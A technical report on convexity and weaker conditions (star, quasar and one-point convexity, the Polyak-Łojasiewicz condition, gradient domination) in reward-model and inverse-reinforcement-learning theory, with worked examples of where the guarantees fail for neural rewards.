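# Convexity assumptions in reward-learning theory, and where they fail for neural reward models

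## How rewards are learned, and where convexity enters

Reward learning methods in machine learning infer a numerical measure of success from human judgement, for tasks where nobody can write the measure down as a formula. For example, no formula scores how helpful an answer to a medical question is, but people can read two answers and say which is better. A reward model is a function with adjustable parameters, fitted to human feedback, that scores responses or, in robotics and games, pairs of a state and an action. Training then pushes a policy, the system that produces the responses, towards high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

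Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use OpenAI's InstructGPT to illustrate the usual training sequence. Engineers pre-train a language model on text. Human labellers rank several of its responses to the same prompt, and the engineers fit a reward model to the rankings. They then fine-tune the language model against that reward model. Theorists want to know whether the fitted reward will be close to the one behind the labellers' choices, and whether a policy trained on it will perform well. Proofs of such guarantees usually assume convexity, and it matters a great deal which part of the problem is assumed to be convex.

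### From comparisons to a loss

Labellers disagree with each other and with themselves, so a model of their choices has to give probabilities. The standard one dates from 1952 and carries the names of Bradley and Terry. In the form that *TODO* (2024), a paper on three-valued preferences, restates, each competitor has a positive strength, and the first beats the second with probability equal to its share of their combined strength. That probability depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths. If the reward r plays the part of the log-strength, the Bradley-Terry model reads:

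P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

With equal rewards, the sigmoid gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, which is why Zhu and colleagues require the parameters to sum to zero. Using the sigmoid also assumes a particular form of noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a wider model in which each response has a random score, and other assumptions about the randomness would give a different curve.

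Fitting means choosing the reward under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. For one comparison, let z be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. The negative log-probability of the verdict is the logistic loss:

loss(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.13 when the labeller's choice has a reward 2 higher than the other response, and 2.13 when its reward is 2 lower. The training objective is the average loss over all comparisons.

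When there are no comparisons, only recordings of a person doing the task, inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from the recordings. In the maximum-entropy version, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the demonstrator chooses among all courses of action available from the same starting point, picking each with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With only two courses available, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Realistic tasks have too many courses to list, because the number grows exponentially with the length of the task, but a 2008 method by Ziebart and colleagues computes the gradient from expected state frequencies instead. The loss has much the same form as before, and most of what follows about convexity applies here too.

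Once the reward model exists, the policy step uses it as a fixed scoring function. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, write the usual objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference. This is useful because the learned reward is only trustworthy for the sort of response that labellers have compared. Zhu and colleagues interpret their analysis as a justification for such penalties.

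### Four properties of a loss

In this section, f is a differentiable function to be minimised and ∇f is its gradient. The definitions below follow the monograph *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) but use different letters.

A function is convex if, for every pair of points x and y,

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x).

The graph of a convex function never dips below any of its tangents. Equivalently, the function's value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points.

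It is strongly convex, with constant m > 0, if

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (m/2)‖y − x‖².

Under strong convexity, a bowl of curvature m fits underneath the curve at every point. The function then has at most one minimiser, rather than the flat floor of many minimisers that convexity alone allows. The norm ‖·‖ need not be ordinary distance, and in reward learning it often measures distance only along the directions in which the data vary.

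Smoothness, with constant M, is the matching upper limit:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (M/2)‖y − x‖².

The curve stays under a steeper bowl, so the slope cannot change abruptly. Smoothness does not imply convexity; plenty of smooth functions have hills.

A function is Lipschitz continuous, with constant G, if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ G‖x − y‖.

This caps the steepness of the curve and places no condition on its shape.

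The logistic loss, as a function of the reward gap z, illustrates all four properties. Its slope lies between −1 and 0, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1. Its curvature is sigmoid(z) · (1 − sigmoid(z)), which is always positive and at most 0.25, so the loss is convex and smooth. It is strongly convex only on a bounded range of gaps, because the curvature falls towards zero as the gap grows, from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.0066 at 5 and about 0.000045 at 10. This is the main reason proofs in this area bound the features and the parameters.

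### Reward values, reward parameters, policies

"The loss is convex" is an incomplete sentence until it says in which variables. Take the reward values first, as if every response had a free number of its own. Each comparison contributes the logistic loss of a difference between two of those numbers. A difference is linear, a convex function of a linear expression is convex, and an average of convex functions is convex. So the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward values, whatever machinery computes them. (It is flat along the direction that raises all the values together, which is the missing zero point again.)

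Nobody trains reward values directly, though. Training adjusts parameters. Suppose the reward is linear, r(x) = θ·φ(x), with a fixed feature vector φ and learned weights θ. The gap in a comparison is then θ·d, where d is the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This is linear in θ, so convexity survives. Zhu and colleagues compute the second derivatives, and along a direction v the curvature comes out as the average over comparisons of

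sigmoid(θ·d) · (1 − sigmoid(θ·d)) · (v·d)².

No term can be negative. If no comparison involves a feature difference along v, all the terms are zero and the data provide no information about that direction. Coverage is how well the comparisons span the directions in which the reward must be accurate for the policy, and the curvature depends directly on it.

With a neural network the gap z depends on θ in a nonlinear way, and the chain rule adds a second piece to the curvature from each comparison:

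sigmoid(z) · (1 − sigmoid(z)) · (slope of z along v)² − sigmoid(−z) · (curvature of z along v).

The second piece can have either sign. For a linear reward it is exactly zero.

A reward model with only two parameters can have a non-convex loss. Let the reward be u·w·x, a network with one input x, one hidden unit and no activation function, and let responses A and B differ by 1 in x, so that the reward gap between them is u·w. If three in four labellers prefer A, the average loss is convex as a function of the gap, with a single minimum at log 3 (about 1.10), where the model predicts 75% and the loss is 0.56. As a function of u and w, the loss has a curve of minimisers where both are positive and a mirror image where both are negative, because flipping both signs leaves the reward unchanged. The origin is halfway between two of these minimisers, (1.05, 1.05) and (−1.05, −1.05), but the loss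 there is 0.69. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The origin is also a stationary point, meaning that the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there never moves, even though some nearby points have lower loss.

The same thing happens outside reward learning. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* gives the example of a film or song recommender that fills in a table of ratings. Squared error is convex in the entries of the table, but it stops being convex once the unknowns are two factors whose product is the table. In both cases the loss function stays the same and only the parameterisation changes.

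In the linear case, Zhu and colleagues hold the features φ fixed. For a language model, φ is typically the pre-trained network without its last layer, so their convexity result covers training only that last layer. They say in a footnote that InstructGPT's reward training can also adjust φ, and that they fix it to simplify the theory.

In the remaining space, that of policies, suppose the policy is a table with a free probability for every response to every prompt. The expected reward is then linear in those probabilities, and the KL penalty is strongly convex in them. Maximising expected reward minus the penalty therefore has a unique solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference policy gives A and B even odds and the reward gap is 1.10, as above, then A's probability is 75% when β = 1. This calculation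 uses only the reward's values, so the result holds for neural and linear rewards alike, even if the reward is mistaken.

Gaur and colleagues object that treating the policy as a table is unrealistic. Several well-known methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), rely on the closed-form solution, but a real language model computes its probabilities from network weights, and strong convexity does not hold in those weights. They add that the methods may still work empirically. Their own analysis assumes weak gradient domination instead of convexity. The distinction between values and parameters therefore also applies to the policy, and a proof can have convexity in the reward parameters but not in the policy parameters, or the reverse.

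### Approximation, estimation and optimisation errors

A trained reward model can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with each other. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review, separate them as follows. Approximation error is the gap between the best function in the chosen class and the best function of any kind. Estimation error, which they call statistical error, comes from having a finite sample in place of the full distribution. Optimisation error is the gap, on the training data, between the loss that the algorithm reached and the lowest loss available in the class. They prove that, on average over samples,

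excess loss ≤ approximation error + 2 × (largest gap in the class between average loss on the sample and true expected loss) + optimisation error.

The inequality does not require convexity. It applies only to loss on the distribution that produced the comparisons, and a policy that has learned to write unusual responses may go outside that distribution.

Convexity does not reduce approximation error, and requiring it can increase that error. Suppose people like short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones. A linear reward whose features are length and difficulty cannot express this preference, because the effect of length has to reverse as difficulty rises. Even the best fit is therefore wrong, although the loss is convex. A neural network could represent the interaction, but *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes a general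 tradeoff in which a larger model class lowers approximation error and can raise estimation error.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, so the class need only contain some increasing transformation of the true reward. That is right for a policy that picks the top-scoring response, but a correct ranking is not obviously enough for the KL-regularised step. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking, but in the example above it moves the optimal policy from 75% A to 90% A.

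For estimation error, the answer depends on what the guarantee is about. Bounds on the expected loss can do without convexity, as the inequality of Jiao and colleagues does. Bounds on the parameters usually cannot. If θ* minimises a strongly convex f with zero gradient there, then

f(θ) − f(θ*) ≥ (m/2)‖θ − θ*‖²,

so a small excess loss forces θ to be near θ*. With m = 0.01, an excess of 0.0001 puts the parameters within 0.14 of the target. With m = 0 it says nothing about them. The standard error bound for linear rewards uses strong convexity for exactly this conversion. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues can prove only a bound with an extra term, which grows with the reward's curvature in its parameters and does not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

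Optimisation error is where convexity does most of its work. Rearranging the definition of convexity with y set to a minimiser x* gives

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − x*).

If the gradient is zero, so is the right-hand side, and x is already as good as x*. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, and an algorithm that only follows the gradient can be relied on to reach one. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* gives convergence rates. For a convex function with bounded gradients, projected gradient descent comes within ε of the minimum in a number of steps of order 1/ε². If the function is also strongly convex and smooth, the number falls to order (M/m) · log(M/ε), which is far smaller unless M/m, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature, is very large. For the logistic loss as a function of a single reward gap, this ratio is about 38 if gaps stay below 5, and about 5,500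 if they may reach 10. The usual substitutes for full convexity, one-point convexity and approximate convexity, each preserve part of the inequality above.

The Bradley-Terry loss still has the right target when the reward is a network. Zhu and colleagues show that with unlimited data the loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, averaged over comparisons. The divergence is never negative and is zero at the true parameters, so they are a global minimum for any reward function, linear or not. The proof does not show how to find that minimum. In their finite-sample argument for linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues allow the fitted model's training loss to exceed the lowest possible value by some ε, which they carry through as an additive term. Running the algorithm for longer shrinks ε when the loss is convex, but this is not guaranteed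 for a network. Many of the analyses that Jiao and colleagues review assume that the optimisation error is zero.

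## Weaker forms of convexity and what each one proves

A convex function satisfies an inequality between every pair of points, but the proof that its stationary points are global minima uses that inequality only between a stationary point and a minimiser. Optimisation theorists have defined weaker conditions, each keeping roughly what some proof needs. These conditions matter for reward models because a network's loss is not convex in its weights but may still satisfy one of them, at least near a good solution.

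Below, f is the loss, x is the vector of parameters, x* is a minimiser and f* is the loss at x*. The gap at x is f(x) − f*. M is the smoothness constant from the previous section.

### Conditions that point towards a minimiser

Star-convexity weakens convexity by requiring the inequality only between each point x and the minimiser x*:

f(x) − f* ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − x*).

The function |x|·(1 − exp(−|x|)) is star-convex but not convex. To the right of zero, its slope rises to 1.14 at x = 2 and then falls back towards 1, but a convex function's slope never decreases. The function is star-convex because its slope times x exceeds its value by x²·exp(−|x|), which is never negative.

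Quasar-convexity loosens the inequality by a factor γ, greater than 0 and at most 1:

γ · (f(x) − f*) ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − x*).

With γ = 1, this is star-convexity. The name quasar-convexity comes from Hinder, Sidford and Sohoni (2019), in *Near-Optimal Methods for Minimizing Star-Convex Functions and Beyond*. They dropped the older name, weak quasi-convexity, because quasi-convex functions need not satisfy the condition. They show that a function with a continuous slope on a closed interval is quasar-convex for some γ exactly when it falls to its minimum and rises after it, with no flat spots elsewhere. The function (1 + x²)^(1/4) − 1, which grows like the square root of |x|, is quasar-convex but not star-convex. Its slope times x is always at least half the gap, so γ = 1/2 works. At x = √15, however, the gap is 1 and the slope times x is only about 0.94, so γ = 1 fails.

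One-point convexity drops the gap from the inequality altogether:

∇f(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0.

Under plain one-point convexity, the downhill direction never makes more than a right angle with the direction toward x*. This requirement is weak enough to allow stationary points that are not minima. For example, the function x⁴/4 − 2x³/3 + x²/2 has slope x(x − 1)², which is either zero or has the same sign as x, so the function is one-point convex with target 0. But the slope is also zero at x = 1, where the function's value is 1/12, above its minimum of 0 at x = 0.

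The strong form puts a floor under the inner product. For some c > 0,

∇f(x)·(x − x*) ≥ c‖x − x*‖².

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) define it this way in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* and give strong star-convexity as another name for it. *Star Quasiconvexity* (2025) uses "strong star-convexity" for a stronger condition, so the name alone doesn't show which inequality a theorem assumes.

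A strongly one-point convex function can be far from convex. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives the example x² + 3 sin²(x). Its curvature ranges from −4 to 8, but its slope times x is at least 0.69x² everywhere, so it is strongly one-point convex with c = 0.69. It is not even star-convex, because at x = 2.25 the slope times x is 3.5, which is less than the gap of 6.9. Conversely, x⁴ is convex but not strongly one-point convex, because its slope times x is 4x⁴, which is less than cx² near zero for any c > 0. So neither convexity nor strong one-point convexity implies the other.

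Adding up the slope along the straight line from x* to x turns the strong form into a statement about the loss itself:

f(x) − f* ≥ (c/2)‖x − x*‖².

The minimiser is therefore unique, and a small gap forces x to be close to it.

Strong quasar-convexity adds γ(μ/2)‖x − x*‖², for some μ > 0, to the left-hand side of the quasar-convexity inequality. *Quasar-Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a function that satisfies this condition but is not star-convex. For a smooth loss, the condition is equivalent to strong one-point convexity, up to constants. Strong one-point convexity implies it because smoothness bounds the gap by (M/2)‖x − x*‖², so half of the term c‖x − x*‖² is at least c/M times the gap, and the other half supplies the squared-distance term.

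### Conditions on the size of the gradient

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, which dates from 1963, involves no target and no direction. For some μ > 0,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*).

Under the PL condition, the loss must be steep wherever there is a gap between it and its minimum. The convergence proof takes two lines. A gradient step of size 1/M lowers a smooth loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2M), which the PL condition guarantees is at least μ/M times the gap. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/M. Karimi and colleagues remark that this proof is simpler than the usual one for strongly convex functions.

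Strong one-point convexity implies the PL condition when the loss is smooth. An inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c‖x − x*‖. Smoothness bounds the gap by (M/2)‖x − x*‖², and combining this with the square of the first bound gives μ = c²/M. The appendix of Karimi and colleagues prints c/M, which fails for x²/20. For x² + 3 sin²(x), c²/M is about 0.06, which is larger than the 1/32 they state for μ.

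The converse fails for (u·w − 1)², a loss that resembles a neural network's because it fits the product of two weights to 1. If both weights are at least 1/2, the PL condition holds with μ = 1. But the minimisers form the curve u·w = 1, and no single point on it can serve as the target of one-point convexity. With (1, 1) as the target, the downhill direction at (2, 0.6) makes more than a right angle with the direction towards (1, 1). Gradient descent reaches a minimiser quickly, but it may end anywhere along the curve.

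The loss for a linear reward can also satisfy the PL condition without being strongly convex. The Bradley-Terry loss for a linear reward is logistic regression on feature differences, and Karimi and colleagues show that logistic regression satisfies the PL condition on any bounded set of parameters. The constant depends on the smallest non-zero singular value of the data matrix, so directions that no comparison covers do not affect it. If the two responses in every comparison had the same length, training would still drive the loss to its minimum at a geometric rate, but the weight on length would stay at its initial value. A fast decrease in the loss is therefore not evidence of good coverage.

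Gradient domination replaces the squared gradient norm with the norm itself, and its weak version allows an additive error. In the notation of Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, who state it for a policy's performance rather than a loss, there are constants χ > 0 and ψ ≥ 0 with

f(x) − f* ≤ χ‖∇f(x)‖ + ψ.

Setting ψ = 0 gives strict gradient domination, under which every stationary point is a global minimum. If the gradient norm is at most G, the PL condition implies the strict version with χ = G/(2μ). The converse is false. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function x⁴ satisfies strict gradient domination with χ = 1/4, but near zero its squared slope shrinks like x⁶ while its gap to the minimum shrinks like x⁴, so no μ satisfies the PL condition.

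When ψ is above zero, the loss at a stationary point can be up to ψ above the minimum. The function with the flat spot at x = 1 satisfies the weak condition between −1 and 2, with χ = 1/3 and ψ = 1/12. For the two-weight reward network of the previous section, the loss at the stationary origin is 0.13 above the minimum, so weak gradient domination on a region containing both points requires ψ to be at least that large. When the loss is smooth, gradient descent brings the gap below ψ + 2Mχ²/T after T steps, and more training shrinks only the second term.

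Most uses of the weak condition are in policy training, which this report covers later. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) assumes the same inequality for deterministic policies. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) derives a version in which the additive error comes from a policy class too small to contain every policy.

### Approximate convexity and the role of bounded parameters

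Approximate convexity keeps the convexity inequality for all pairs of points in a set and allows it to fail by a fixed amount ε:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) − ε.

This condition is natural for a convex function plus a small disturbance. If the disturbance is at most a in size and at most b in slope, and no two points of the set are more than D apart, then the condition holds with ε = 2a + bD. The bound includes the slope because a fine ripple can reverse the gradient even when its height is tiny.

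To see what the condition gives, put y = x*:

f(x) − f* ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − x*) + ε.

The inner product is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to x*. Write g for the gradient norm at x. The distance is at most the diameter D, so

f(x) − f* ≤ gD + ε.

This is weak gradient domination with χ = D and ψ = ε, and it relies on the assumption of bounded parameters. Without a limit on the distance to x*, the gap can be large even when the gradient is small, because a gentle slope can continue for a long way. A gradient norm of 0.001 guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 + ε when D = 10, but only 1 + ε when D = 1,000. D can be large in a large network even when each weight barely moves. If each of a billion weights can range over an interval of width 0.01, the diameter of the set is about 316.

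The same step appears in policy optimisation. A proof in *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings* (2021) bounds the optimality gap by a constant times the diameter of the parameter set times the smallest gradient norm reached during training. For quasar-convex functions, the argument gives a gap of at most gD/γ, with no additive term, where g is the gradient norm, D is the diameter and γ is the quasar-convexity parameter.

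When the parameters must stay in a bounded set, the best point may lie on the boundary, where the gradient need not be small, so the algorithm may never drive g towards zero. Cesani and colleagues therefore state their condition for the projected step, which is the movement left after the algorithm has put the parameters back inside the set.

The bound is useless if ε is 0.69 or more, because a reward model that gives every response the same score has a logistic loss of 0.69, which is already within 0.69 of the minimum since the loss can't be negative. A function can also require a large ε even when its non-convexity does little harm to gradient descent. For x² + 3 sin²(x), the PL condition guarantees that gradient descent reaches the minimum, at x = 0. But the tangent at x = 2.25 passes about 3.4 above that minimum, so ε must be at least 3.4 on any set containing both points.

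### Which condition implies which

Some of these conditions imply others without further assumptions, while other implications require smoothness, bounded gradients or bounded parameters. The conditions therefore cannot be ranked in a single order from strongest to weakest.

- Strong convexity ⇒ convexity ⇒ star-convexity ⇒ quasar-convexity ⇒ one-point convexity, with no further assumptions.
- Strong convexity with constant m ⇒ strong one-point convexity with c = m.
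- Strong one-point convexity and smoothness ⇒ the PL condition with μ = c²/M.
- The PL condition and gradients of length at most G ⇒ gradient domination with χ = G/(2μ).
- Quasar-convexity on a set of diameter D ⇒ gradient domination with χ = D/γ.
- Convexity ⇒ approximate convexity with ε = 0. Approximate convexity on a set of diameter D ⇒ weak gradient domination with χ = D and ψ = ε.

Karimi and colleagues prove a longer chain of implications, which includes a version of strong one-point convexity that uses the nearest minimiser instead of a fixed target. This version allows a flat region of minimisers, and it too implies the PL condition for smooth functions. The weakest condition in their chain is quadratic growth, which requires a function's value to exceed its minimum by at least a constant times the squared distance to the nearest minimiser. Quadratic growth alone is not enough to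 prove convergence to a global minimum, because it allows local minima that are not global.

### One gradient step under strong one-point convexity

Suppose gradient descent moves from x to x⁺ = x − η∇f(x), where η is the step size. Expanding the squared distance to the target gives an exact equation:

‖x⁺ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2η∇f(x)·(x − x*) + η²‖∇f(x)‖².

The middle term brings the parameters closer to x*. By strong one-point convexity it removes at least 2ηc‖x − x*‖². The last term is the cost of overshooting, and limiting it takes a bound on the gradient. Smoothness provides one. A step of size 1/M would lower the loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2M), and the loss cannot fall by more than the gap, which is at most (M/2)‖x − x*‖². Hence ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ M‖x − x*‖, and

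‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηc + η²M²)‖x − x*‖².

The factor is below 1 exactly when 0 < η < 2c/M², and it is smallest at η = c/M², where it equals 1 − c²/M². So the squared distance to x* shrinks geometrically, and getting within a distance δ takes on the order of (M/c)² · log(1/δ) steps. Running the algorithm does not require knowing x*. For x² + 3 sin²(x), with c = 0.69 and M = 8, the step size must stay below about 0.022, and at the best step size the bound on the squared distance halves roughly every 90 steps.

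The number of steps was of order M/m for a strongly convex function, so weakening the assumption has squared the ratio. For the logistic loss, the earlier ratio of 38 for reward gaps below 5 becomes about 1,400, and the ratio of 5,500 for gaps up to 10 becomes about 30 million. Part of this increase comes from the algorithm. Hinder and colleagues give an accelerated method for strongly quasar-convex functions that uses momentum and chooses how much by binary search at each step. With the constants of a smooth, strongly one-point convex function, their bound on the number of steps is of order M/c, up to logarithmic factors.

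Some proofs assume only that gradients never exceed a length G. The overshoot then no longer vanishes near the target, and the expansion gives

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηc)‖x − x*‖² + η²G².

For η < 1/(2c), the parameters approach x* until the squared distance is about ηG²/(2c), after which the bound doesn't guarantee that they get any closer. With a smaller step size, they end up closer to x* but approach it more slowly. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random sample of comparisons, and the same inequality holds for it on average if G² bounds the mean squared length of the estimates.

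The condition often holds only within some ball around x*. With exact gradients and an admissible step size, the distance to x* never increases, so a run that starts inside the ball stays inside. Noisy gradients can move the parameters out of the ball. *An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) therefore proves only that stochastic gradient descent stays near the target with constant probability, for losses that are one-point convex after averaging over the noise. A later section discusses whether a trained network's loss meets such a condition.

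Now set c = 0, the plain form of one-point convexity. All that remains of the expansion is

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² + η²‖∇f(x)‖².

The only term besides the old distance has the wrong sign, so the inequality cannot give a rate or even guarantee that the distance falls. Safran and colleagues explain that the gradient may be arbitrarily close to perpendicular to the direction of the minimum. The function with slope x(x − 1)² shows the problem in one dimension. Gradient descent from x = 1.5 with step size 0.5 approaches x = 1, where the slope is zero, and never gets past it to the minimum at 0.

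Quasar-convexity avoids this without needing a positive c, because its inner product is at least γ times the gap. Smoothness also gives ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2M(f(x) − f*), and the expansion becomes

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − 2η(γ − ηM)(f(x) − f*).

For any step size η below γ/M, every step with a positive gap reduces the squared distance in proportion to that gap. The total reduction cannot exceed the starting squared distance R², so the gap cannot stay large for long. Hinder and colleagues cite a sharper analysis showing that gradient descent with step size 1/M brings the gap below a target α in order MR²/(γα) steps. This is slower than geometric convergence, and the guarantee covers the loss rather than the parameters, since a quasar-convex function can have many minimisers.

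### What is lost with full convexity

For a convex loss, the loss at the average of any two parameter settings is never higher than the average of their losses. This is why many proofs can bound the loss at the mean of all the parameters visited during training. The function x² + 3 sin²(x) violates this inequality despite its strong one-point convexity. Its values at 0 and π average 4.9, but its value halfway between them is 5.5. Of the weaker conditions, only approximate convexity guarantees the inequality, and only up to an error of ε.

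Among the weaker conditions, only strong one-point convexity and the strong form of quasar-convexity guarantee a unique minimiser. Under the PL condition, two training runs can reach the same minimal loss with different parameters. If the two reward models disagree only about responses unlike any that labellers compared, we cannot tell from the loss which model is right.

Nor does any of these conditions provide a statistical error bound. Strong convexity does not provide one alone either, but it leaves much less to prove. Let f_n be the loss on n comparisons, x̂ its minimiser, and x* now the true parameters, which minimise the expected loss f. The training loss at x̂ is no higher than at x*, so strong convexity of f_n, applied to that pair, gives

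‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ (2/m)‖∇f_n(x*)‖.

The right-hand side is the gradient at one fixed point. It is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it shrinks like 1/√n.

Suppose instead that the expected loss f is only strongly one-point convex around x*. The gradient of f_n is zero at x̂, and the same kind of argument gives

‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ (1/c)‖∇f(x̂) − ∇f_n(x̂)‖.

Here the two gradients have to agree at x̂. Because x̂ depends on the data, a proof must show that they agree at every point where x̂ might be, which becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. The PL condition for f_n instead gives a bound on the distance from x* to the nearest minimiser of the training loss, which need not be the one that training found.

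Weak gradient domination does not remove the need for data in policy training either. Cesani and colleagues construct problems that satisfy this condition but on which every algorithm needs on the order of 1/α² trial runs to come within α of the best policy, so reducing α tenfold takes about a hundred times as many runs. They note that this lower bound holds even when ψ = 0.

In the table, T is the number of gradient steps, R the starting distance to x*, and g the gradient norm at x.

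| Condition | What it proves | Supporting assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity (m) | Unique minimiser; steps of order M/m times a logarithm; control between all pairs | Smoothness |
| Convexity | Stationary points are global minima; gap of order MR²/T; control between all pairs | Smoothness; a minimiser at finite distance |
| Star- and quasar-convexity (γ) | Stationary points are global minima; gap of order MR²/(γT) | Smoothness; a minimiser at finite distance |
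| One-point convexity | No rate; stationary points may not be minima | None would suffice for a rate without a stronger inequality |
| Strong one-point convexity (c) | Unique minimiser; squared distance falls by a factor 1 − c²/M² per step | Smoothness and step size c/M²; with only bounded gradients, convergence to a ball |
| PL condition (μ) | Stationary points are global minima; gap falls by a factor 1 − μ/M per step | Smoothness and step size 1/M |
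| Weak gradient domination (χ, ψ) | Gap at most χg + ψ; at most ψ + 2Mχ²/T after T steps | Smoothness, for the rate |
| Approximate convexity (ε) | Gap at most gD + ε; control between pairs up to ε | Parameters in a set of diameter D |

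## Rewards inferred from demonstrations: global optima for linear rewards, stationary points for others

When the data are recordings of an expert doing a task, even computing the loss of one candidate reward requires solving a planning problem, because the loss depends on how someone with that reward would behave. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has two levels. The outer level adjusts the reward parameters θ to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible, and the inner level computes the behaviour that each θ predicts. The outer problem is a maximisation, so the useful property is concavity. A function is concave when its negative is convex, and every stationary point of a concave function is a global maximum.

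### The reward outside, the behaviour inside

In state s the expert takes action a, earns r(s, a; θ) and moves to a random next state s′. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks rewards at each further step, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Real experts do not always take the best action. The model allows for this by adding to each step's reward the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choice is. The soft-optimal policy π_θ maximises the expected discounted sum of reward and entropy. Its action probabilities are

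π_θ(a|s) = exp(Q_θ(s, a) − V_θ(s)),

where Q_θ(s, a) = r(s, a; θ) + γE[V_θ(s′)] and V_θ(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q_θ(s, a)) over all actions. V_θ(s) is the soft value of the state, meaning the most reward plus entropy that any policy can collect from there.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose θ to maximise the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

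L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)].

### Why the likelihood is concave for a linear reward

The concavity is hard to see in this form. A journal version of the same work, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, rewrites L. The log-probability of an action is Q_θ − V_θ, which equals the reward, plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the present one. Along the expert's path these soft values cancel in pairs, and only the one for the starting state s₀ remains:

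L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t; θ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)].

If the reward is linear, r = θ·φ(s, a), then the expert's return is linear in θ. For any fixed policy, reward plus entropy is also linear in θ, apart from a constant, because the policy's entropy does not depend on the reward. The soft value is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. L is therefore a linear function minus a convex one, which is concave.

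If each demonstration is a single choice between A, with feature value 1, and B, with feature value 0, L is again the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. If the expert picks A three times in four, L(θ) = 0.75θ − log(1 + exp(θ)), which has a maximum of about −0.56 at θ ≈ 1.10.

With a neural reward, neither the expert's return nor the return of a fixed policy is linear in θ, so both steps of the argument fail. L is still concave in the table of reward values, as the Bradley-Terry loss was convex in them, but training adjusts the weights. The gradient shows what goes wrong:

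∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r(s_t, a_t; θ)] − E_πθ[Σ γᵗ ∇r(s_t, a_t; θ)].

For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector, so a zero gradient of the training objective means the learned policy and the expert have the same expected features. For a network, ∇r depends on θ and can be zero for reasons unrelated to behaviour. For example, the two-weight reward u·w·x has ∇r = (w·x, u·x), so u = w = 0 is a stationary point whatever the expert did.

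### Strong duality

The older maximum-entropy formulation has no likelihood in it. It considers every policy whose expected discounted features equal the expert's and selects the one with the most entropy. Solving this constrained problem requires one Lagrange multiplier per feature. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, these multipliers are the reward weights, that maximum likelihood is the dual of maximum entropy, and that strong duality holds, so there is no gap between the two optimal values. In the example, a 75/25 choice has an entropy of 0.56, and the highest log-likelihood is −0.56. (The published theorem omits the minus sign.)

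A dual problem always has this concave form, so duality gives a second proof of concavity. It also guarantees that the learned policy earns exactly the expert's return under every reward that is linear in the features, because the policy matches the expert's features. That includes the true reward, if it is linear in them, even when the fitted weights are wrong. If the features leave out something the expert cares about, such as how much noise a robot makes, the guarantee does not cover it.

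### Known dynamics and the number of recordings

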